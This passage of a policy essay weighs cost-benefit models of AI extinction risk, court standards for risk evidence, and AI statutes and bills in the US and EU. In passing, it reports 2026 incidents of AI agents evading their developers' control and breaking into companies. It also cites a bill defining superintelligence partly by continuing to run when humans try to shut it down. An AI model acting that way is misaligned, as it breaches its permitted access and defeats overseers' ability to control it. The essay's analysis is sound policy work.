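The model's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. A life is valued at $10 million, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the optimal spending is zero.

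Jones then ran ten million simulations in which the total risk ranged from 0 to 2% and the other assumptions also varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These figures, from the March 2025 version, seem much too high on the paper's own assumptions. If output stays at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, any spending would be worthwhile only if the total risk were above about 2.4%, and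 the best level of spending in the main case would be zero.

Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is equivalent to somewhat more than 5% of output a year for twenty years. But they would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk.

The model's least certain input is how much spending reduces the risk. On Jones's main assumption, $100 billion would remove about 0.12% of the total risk, less than a quarter of what the $100 billion law would have to remove to justify its cost when the risk is 0.38%. Nobody has measured this effect, and a law need not reduce risk at the same rate as research spending. It might reduce risk a great deal by requiring a cheap test before release, or it might set up an expensive licensing system that has no effect.

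### Why governments might spend too little

In a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh argues that societies spend too little on preventing extinction, whichever way they calculate the costs and benefits. He starts from the standard economic measure of welfare, which adds up everyone's well-being over time and gives later years less weight. He then multiplies each year's well-being by a term that is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterward. A recession lowers well-being for a while, but extinction reduces it to zero in every later year.

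He then gives several reasons why decision-makers would undervalue safety. Future generations can't vote or pay for protection. A developer keeps the profits from a more capable system, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer one. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. And each country can hope that others will pay for safety, because making AI safer in one country protects people everywhere.

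If Congress counted all of the world's eight billion people at the dollar value the US puts on a life, a $100 billion law would need to cut the risk by less than one in a million to break even. Even someone who puts the total risk at one in a million could then find the law worthwhile, provided it removed nearly all of that risk. In practice, agencies mostly count their own country's residents, and lower-income countries usually put a lower dollar value on a life.

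Leigh explains why spending might be too low, but not how much would be right. In support, he quotes Jones's average of 8%, which has the same problem as the model it comes from. He also treats uncertainty as a reason to do more, partly because policymakers may underestimate the risk. But they may also overestimate it, and if the two errors are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out in an expected-value calculation.

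Leigh wants governments to consider how a new technology changes the annual chance of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. He points out that a country that doubles both its output and its extinction risk has done much worse than its national accounts suggest.

### When the stakes overwhelm everything else

Leigh also mentions the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem", which concerned climate change. It applies when probabilities have a fat tail, meaning that they fall slowly as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and each disaster ten times as costly is only five times less likely. The expected losses are then $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and so on, and their total grows without limit. If each larger disaster were twenty times less likely, the expected losses would halve each time and total only $20 billion.

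Weitzman showed that people who are unsure how bad things could get may face a fat tail because they have too little data to rule out the worst. There is then no upper limit on what they should pay for protection, unless the possible loss is limited. Extinction sets such a limit if only the lives of people now alive count. If the fat-tailed example stops at $1 quadrillion, the last step before the value of all American lives, the expected loss is $150 billion. More than half of that comes from the largest disaster, for which there is the least evidence.

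Some people remove this limit by counting everyone who might ever live. Leigh cites an estimate that allows for a billion billion future people for every person who has lived so far, or about 10²⁹ in all. A law that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save a billion lives on average, and no cost could outweigh it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any cost. As with the worst-case rule, an opponent could reverse the result just by suggesting that the law might raise the risk by as much.

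The usual reply is that a 1% risk is far larger than Pascal's tiny chance. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, and nobody thinks it irrational to insure against one. Even the 1-in-48,000 cut in risk that would justify a $100 billion law is larger than the 1 in 100,000 in the EPA's example. These comparisons answer the objection that the probability is too small to act on, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that nobody can justify the 1% estimate.

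The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the far-future calculations on different grounds. They usually assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will go on to enjoy an enormous future. But if the danger is high now, it may stay high, and then humanity probably won't last long whatever a law does today. Suppose that each century humanity survives has value v, and that each carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

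v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth. Now suppose that a law removes a share f of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, and reaching its end safely is worth v/r, counting this century. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

If the risk is the same in every century, a law that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Someone who is very pessimistic about every century therefore can't use that pessimism to show that the law is enormously valuable.

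Defenders of the far-future calculations answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall once people learn to control technologies such as AI. If the risk fell from 20% this century to 0.1% in each later century, surviving this century would give humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would add an expected 20. The argument therefore depends on a forecast of how safe the world will be for thousands of years, which is even harder to test than a forecast for 2100.

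A legislator can avoid this dispute by counting only people alive now. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations. The case for the $100 billion law depends only on Americans alive today, so Thorstad's objection doesn't affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures if the 1% were well founded.

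## What the law requires of a risk estimate

The legal meaning of "well founded" depends on who imposes the restriction and where. A US agency that restricts an industry may have to show a court that the risk is significant, while Congress can usually pass the same restriction without showing a court any evidence. European courts expect some scientific evidence even from political bodies. None of these standards requires an exact probability, and lawmakers writing AI statutes have so far avoided setting one.

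### The benzene decision

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuel and solvents. Studies had linked high exposures to leukemia, but OSHA had made no finding that 10 parts per million caused the disease. It relied instead on its policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level is safe until someone proves otherwise and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it did not ask for comments on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

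The U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's benzene limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that the agency must first find that a workplace poses a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought part of the statute was invalid because Congress had not told the agency how safe was safe enough for substances like benzene.

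Three of the justices said OSHA had to show that benzene at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. But they called this requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket" and said the agency had no duty to calculate an exact probability. They said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor. They also allowed OSHA to err on the side of protection, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions.

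The phrase "more likely than not" applies to the claim that the risk is significant, not to the harm itself. If Congress gave an AI regulator a statute like OSHA's, the regulator would only have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is probably too high to ignore. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is nearly four times the justices' figure of one in a thousand.

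The regulator would still need substantial evidence for its finding, and no court has decided whether a survey of experts qualifies. A developer challenging the rule could quote Hinton, who described estimates like his own as wild guesses. The regulator could more easily defend a finding based on evidence about bounded disasters, such as records of AI agents breaking into companies.

OSHA lost because it had made no finding, not because the risk was too small. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is about 1 in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career, half the level the justices gave as an example of a risk that might be significant. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low but argued that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million, this time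 with a risk assessment.

The three justices also noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance is safe, instead of making the government prove that it is dangerous. OSHA's policy failed partly because Congress had not done this in the workplace safety law. Narayanan and Kapoor think whoever wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof, while their critics think developers should. Congress could write either rule into an AI statute.

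### Numerical goals for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, went further than the justices and put numbers on acceptable risk. Its safety goals include two limits for people who live near a nuclear plant:

- Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

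If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first goal allows 5 in 10 million. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, a hundred times that limit. A total AI risk of one in a million would easily meet the goal. A legislature that applied the reactor standard to AI would reach opposite conclusions depending on whose estimate it used, and it would have no equivalent of the component tests engineers use to estimate reactor risk.

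Even for reactors, the goals are not binding rules, so an operator doesn't break the law just because someone calculates a risk above 0.1%. The NRC adopted the goals in a policy statement, which has mainly influenced how it decides whether to order changes to existing plants. According to NRC (1998), the commissioners told their staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough".

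The goals also leave out some things that would matter for AI. They limit the risk to an individual, so an accident that kills everyone at once counts no more than scattered accidents that give each person the same chance of dying. They don't cover the contaminated land that made Chernobyl so damaging to society. Because they use annual averages, they can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators lower a reactor's coolant level for maintenance. The risk from AI might likewise be concentrated in the weeks when a company first runs a much more capable model.

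### What a legislature needs

Congress has legislated against an extinction risk before. In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 meters across within 15 years. The act calls these objects a "serious and credible threat to humankind" and mentions the extinction of the dinosaurs. It contains no probability, although scientists had estimated the chance of an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs at roughly one in 100 million per year.

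The asteroid law is good evidence that a legislature can act against a very unlikely disaster. It is weaker evidence that a legislature should restrict AI companies, because it funds telescopes without restricting anyone. A law that funds AI testing or research would be a closer parallel to it. The asteroid law also shows that a statutory deadline doesn't guarantee the work will be finished on time, since NASA had found fewer than half of the objects when the 15 years ran out.

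Congress needs little evidence even when it restricts a business. For ordinary economic regulation, American courts ask only whether a legislature could rationally have believed that the law would serve a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require a license to train the largest models without citing any estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe.

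Laws that restrict speech have to meet a higher standard. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), a case about cable television, the Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. But it did not ask for a probability there either, and it gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions. If judges treated publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) as speech, a ban on open models would need a much stronger evidentiary record than a licensing law.

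Courts give legislators this freedom partly because voters can replace them. In the benzene case, *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Marshall wrote in a dissent for four justices that courts presume the democratic process will correct unwise laws. He was arguing about how to read a statute, and his dissent is not binding. As a general assumption, this is reasonable for an AI restriction that turns out to be foolish, because a later Congress can repeal it, but voters could not correct a failure to act that ended in extinction.

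European courts expect more from political bodies. In 1998 the Council, which represents EU member governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to human medicine. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think the evidence justified a ban, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

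The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. It ruled that the institutions could act before there was conclusive proof or people were harmed, but not on "mere conjecture". The available science had to adequately support the claim of a risk, even if nobody had fully demonstrated the risk's existence or size. The institutions could disagree with their scientific committee if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

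Under this test, the EU could now cite the agents that evaded their developers' control in 2026 as evidence for a measure against such systems. A measure justified only by the chance of human extinction would be harder to defend. Its opponents would argue that the path from a breached company to extinction is conjecture, and the court would have to decide whether arguments like Carlsmith's count as science, which does not depend on whether his 5% estimate is accurate.

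### What the AI statutes quantify

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

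Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

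New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That ban would have required somebody to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped it and brought the law close to California's, including the threshold of 50 people. The final law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about risk, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

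The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

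A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each one. They can give the estimate in numbers, broad bands or words, and they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Of the rules described here, the code comes closest to requiring a numerical probability, but a company can meet the probability requirement by writing "low" and explaining why.

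The table also includes two federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Harm or risk | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days |
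| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Significant effects on the market, health, safety, rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain security |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers, depending on revenue and resources | "Imminent catastrophic risk" for emergency orders | Audits and incident reports; commerce secretary can suspend a model |
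| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Testing and outside evaluation; a federal judge can halt a model |

None of these five sets a probability. They use countable quantities, such as computing operations, revenue, injuries and dollars. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and revenue is hardly a guide, but a company can use either to tell fairly clearly whether the law applies to it. The word "material" in California's definition does require some judgement about probability. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a 1% or a 0.01% chance is material, and it leaves large developers to choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

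The harm thresholds are also tiny compared with the disasters that dominate the debate about p(doom). A global catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as California's threshold of 50. SB 53 and the EU code both list loss of control as a possible cause of harm, so they cover developments that might lead to an existential catastrophe. But people can support rules against AI systems that kill more than 50 people without believing that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

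### Federal bills in December 2026

The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in September would have required developers to take reasonable precautions. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those precautions and sent government auditors to test models. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

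American judges have a well-known way of deciding what is reasonable, and it uses a probability. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the resulting loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a $10 million test would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The test prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent under this formula. If the chance is one in a million, the test prevents an expected loss of only $1 million, and skipping it is reasonable. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but a federal duty of care could still leave judges to decide how likely the disaster is, a question Congress had avoided.

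Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the senators still lacked a bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election.

Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Before Senate Democrats chose their leader on December 1, Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). On December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become legislation (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Lawmakers also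 hadn't agreed whether federal rules should replace state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

As of early December, the senators' proposal was not law, and there was no sign that they had settled on a text. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January will have to be introduced again. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests that he might veto a new law. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

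The federal government has acted without a new statute. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Under a voluntary White House scheme, the government can also get up to 30 days of early access to new models. But no mandatory national framework specifies what level of risk is too high.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Congress has refused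 to grant a similar power before. According to the benzene opinion, it would not let the labor secretary shut down plants unilaterally because of an imminent danger. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing the harm in the table through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the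 draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident has yet caused damage on the scale the draft requires, judging by those that leading laboratories have disclosed.

The word "imminent" in both proposals excludes most of the risk Hubinger described. His estimate covers ten years and depends mainly on superintelligence, while Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction right now. A judge who fully accepted both men's views could still find that no current model presents an imminent risk. An imminence test works well for a model that is about to help someone release a virus, but badly if the danger comes from a long series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last.

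Sanders and Representative Greg Casar avoid this problem by defining a type of system to forbid rather than a level of risk. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials could test for some of these abilities without estimating anyone's chance of dying. But the definition has to be right, and AI already speeds up AI research at the leading companies.

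### A legal limit on probability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a more direct approach, which is to set a limit on the risk itself. A company might, for example, have to show that its model raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Companies now mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

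Koessler and her coauthors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because capabilities matter only insofar as they lead to harm. A highly capable model could be safe behind strong protections, while a less capable one might be dangerous if anyone could download it. But they think nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to base decisions mainly on those estimates. They recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. They also think governments, not companies, are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

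A regulator can sensibly use an unreliable risk estimate to decide which AI capabilities to restrict. Suppose it wants the annual chance of an AI-enabled epidemic to stay below 1 in 10,000. Its scientists judge that a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen would break that limit, so the regulator forbids the release of such a model without specified safeguards. An inspector can then run a trial to measure how much a model helps novices. The scientists may have misjudged which capability would break the limit, but they can publish their reasoning and correct it without changing the statute.

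Enforcing the probability would be much harder. Imagine a law that allows each new model at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe. One company's models just meet the limit, while another's each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk, a thousand times the limit. After 100 releases each, the first company has a 99.99% chance of having caused no catastrophe, and the second has a 90% chance. A clean record would therefore barely help an inspector tell the two companies apart.

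The inspector would have to judge the company's calculation instead. The company has most of the information and a strong incentive to produce an estimate just below the limit. An argument that the risk is one in a million also gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake. The regulator could prescribe a standard method with the same assumptions for every company. This would make the estimates comparable and harder to manipulate, but a wrong assumption in the method would affect every company's estimate.

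A limit for each model would not limit the total risk either. If 20 companies each released five models a year, each with a one in a million risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. To cap the total, the government would have to divide an allowance among competitors, some of them outside its jurisdiction, and decide how to count a model that another company has adapted.

### Whose freedom counts

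A legislature can satisfy the courts and still act unfairly. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government should not close shops on Sundays just because most citizens think God requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a p(doom) is such a belief, since an informed person can look at all the available evidence and reasonably reject the estimate.

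Their argument has some support in John Rawls, who did much to develop the principle. He thought citizens deciding the most basic political questions could rely on scientific conclusions when these are not controversial, and estimates of extinction risk are extremely controversial. But governments often act on disputed predictions. Central banks raise interest rates on forecasts that many economists reject, and people lose their jobs as a result. If a law were legitimate only when every reasonable person accepted the forecast behind it, governments could do very little about the future.

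Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that economic forecasting methods have a track record that critics can examine. A factory owner who objects to an interest rate can show how often the bank's model has been wrong, but nobody can check a p(doom) estimate this way.

Another reply from supporters of regulation is that allowing development restricts people too. If AI companies are creating a risk of extinction, they are imposing it on eight billion people who never agreed to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Nobody thinks that the liberty to risk one's own life includes the right to risk other people's.

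This reply shows that a government doesn't stay neutral by doing nothing. Restricting AI takes some freedom from developers because of a belief they reject, but leaving it unrestricted makes people who believe the danger is real live with it because others reject that belief. However, the two sides disagree about whether there is any real danger. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion will say that the companies impose no more danger than many ordinary activities do. The consent argument therefore needs some evidence that the risk is not negligible.

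The argument also applies to restrictions. A patient who would have lived if AI had produced a cure two years earlier did not consent to the delay. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission to develop AI or to restrict it, and the nearest substitute is a vote. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". That is a good reason for Congress to take up the subject, but it doesn't settle whether restrictions are legitimate, because Narayanan and Kapoor's principle exists partly to protect people from majorities.

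The most reasonable compromise is to require better evidence for laws that impose heavier burdens. Having to report a serious breach within 15 days is a small burden on a developer, and the breaches of 2026 are enough to justify it. Even someone who thinks human extinction is impossible can accept that reason. A permanent ban on releasing open models could destroy a business, and a reasonable owner could reject a survey median as sufficient justification for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against the ban but weak against the reporting rule.

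### Which measures experts favored

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which kinds of law and policy might reduce the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. In their Delphi study for the research institute RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, the specialists considered 11 categories of measures over three rounds. They rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most of them.

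The experts thought the two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. Romanosky and colleagues suggest improving the promising measures with structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

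The low rating for strict rules is not strong evidence that they would fail to make AI safer. A measure can look unpromising because it wouldn't work or because Congress seems unlikely to pass it, and the experts saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years. A legislator needs to know whether a rule would work, because her own vote helps decide whether it passes. The published findings also include no estimate, in percentage points, of how much any measure would lower the risk, and a cost-benefit analysis requires one.

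RAND published the results in March 2026, but the experts answered in January and February 2025. Since then, California has passed SB 53, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and more than half of voters in an election have said in an exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Romanosky and colleagues' conclusion that progress might depend on the states has held up well so far. The experts' doubts about mandatory audits look less secure, because the FRONTIER Act would require such audits and Anthropic's own draft would require regular outside evaluations.

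## When to legislate under uncertainty

Some of the answers RAND's experts gave at the start of 2025 were out of date within two years. That might make a legislator prefer to wait until people know more, but economists have worked out how to value waiting, and by their reasoning it is sometimes better to act early.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from a paper that the economist Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of land that people can preserve or develop. If they preserve it now, they can still develop it later, when they know more about what each use is worth. If they develop it now, they can't go back. The gain from keeping the choice open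 is its option value:

option value = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of choosing without learning

This is never negative, because people who learn something can always ignore it.

The same reasoning applies to a law. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the law would prevent $1,500 billion of harm. If AI is safe, the law would prevent nothing. The law would cost $50 billion up to 2030 and $150 billion after that. In 2030, everyone finds out whether AI is dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the table is in billions of dollars.

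| Choice | Net benefit if AI is dangerous | Net benefit if AI is safe | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | 1,300 | −200 | 100 |
| Wait until 2030, if all the harm would come later | 1,350 | 0 | 270 |
| Wait until 2030, if half the harm would come sooner | 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Pass the law now and repeal it in 2030 if AI is safe | 1,300 | −50 | 220 |

If all the harm would come after 2030, waiting is best. A legislature that waited but learned nothing would still pass the law in 2030 and could expect a benefit of $150 billion. Learning raises the expected benefit to $270 billion, so the option value of waiting is $120 billion. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

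If half the harm would come before 2030, waiting is still slightly better than passing the permanent law, but much worse than passing a law the legislature can repeal. When a law is easy to repeal, the legislature can use what it learns whether it acts now or waits, so it only has to decide whether the law is worth its cost for the first four years.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite implications for when to act. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. A forest that the smoke kills may never recover, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

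In Pindyck's first model, the harm from a pollutant rises and falls unpredictably. With a discount rate of 4% and harm that typically changes by about 20% a year, his formula implies that a government should wait to act until the harm is twice as high as ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. This result suits pollution, which does its damage gradually and which a government can stop adding to at any time, but it is a poor guide to extinction because no government could act afterwards.

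A premature AI law can do permanent damage too. Companies would spend money complying with it, and the officials and auditors whose jobs depended on it would have a reason to defend it after it stopped being useful. If it delayed a medical advance, some patients would die waiting for it.

### What waiting until 2030 might cost

The forecasts give a rough idea of what a delay could cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If the catastrophe killed 10% of Americans, or 34 million people, the loss would be about $480 trillion at $14.2 million per statistical life.

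Suppose also that a law passed today would remove 10% of the risk. This is purely an assumption, and no study supports it. The expected cost of waiting until 2030 is then

probability of catastrophe by 2030 × 10% × $480 trillion

or about $38 billion if progress is slow and $480 billion if it is rapid.

A legislator has to compare this with what waiting saves. If the law costs $20 billion a year, waiting four years saves $80 billion. She should then wait if progress will be slow and act if it will be rapid. Since she doesn't know which to expect, she should act if she thinks the chance of rapid progress is more than about 9%. That assumes she can repeal the law later. If she can't, she also has to count the option value she gives up by acting now.

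The calculation is very sensitive to what happens after 2030. Under rapid progress, the panel's median rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100, so most of the risk comes later. If waiting made the eventual law slightly worse, so that it removed 9% of the later risk instead of 10%, that alone would cost about $430 billion. If people used the four years to write a slightly better law, one that removed 11%, they would gain the same amount. (Neither figure is discounted.)

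In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended choices that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

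It is already fairly late to legislate on chatbots before people depend on them. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It is still early for superintelligence, which doesn't exist, so nobody depends on it. A ban would be easier to impose today than after hospitals and armies had come to rely on the technology, but lawmakers would have to write it without having seen a superintelligent system.

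### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Slower adoption is a compromise between a ban and no restriction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might have disastrous uses.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it strikes, half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't give it up, and they go on causing damage worth one to five times what they produce. Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After t quiet years, the chance that one is still on its way is

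0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t))

This falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But when they assume that the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

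The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They got the 20% by doubling a median of about 10% from an AI Impacts survey, so doubts about that survey apply to the timetable too. Their model is also about how businesses use a technology. If the main danger comes from a company building superintelligence in its own laboratory, keeping AI out of schools and banks for 40 years would do little to prevent it.

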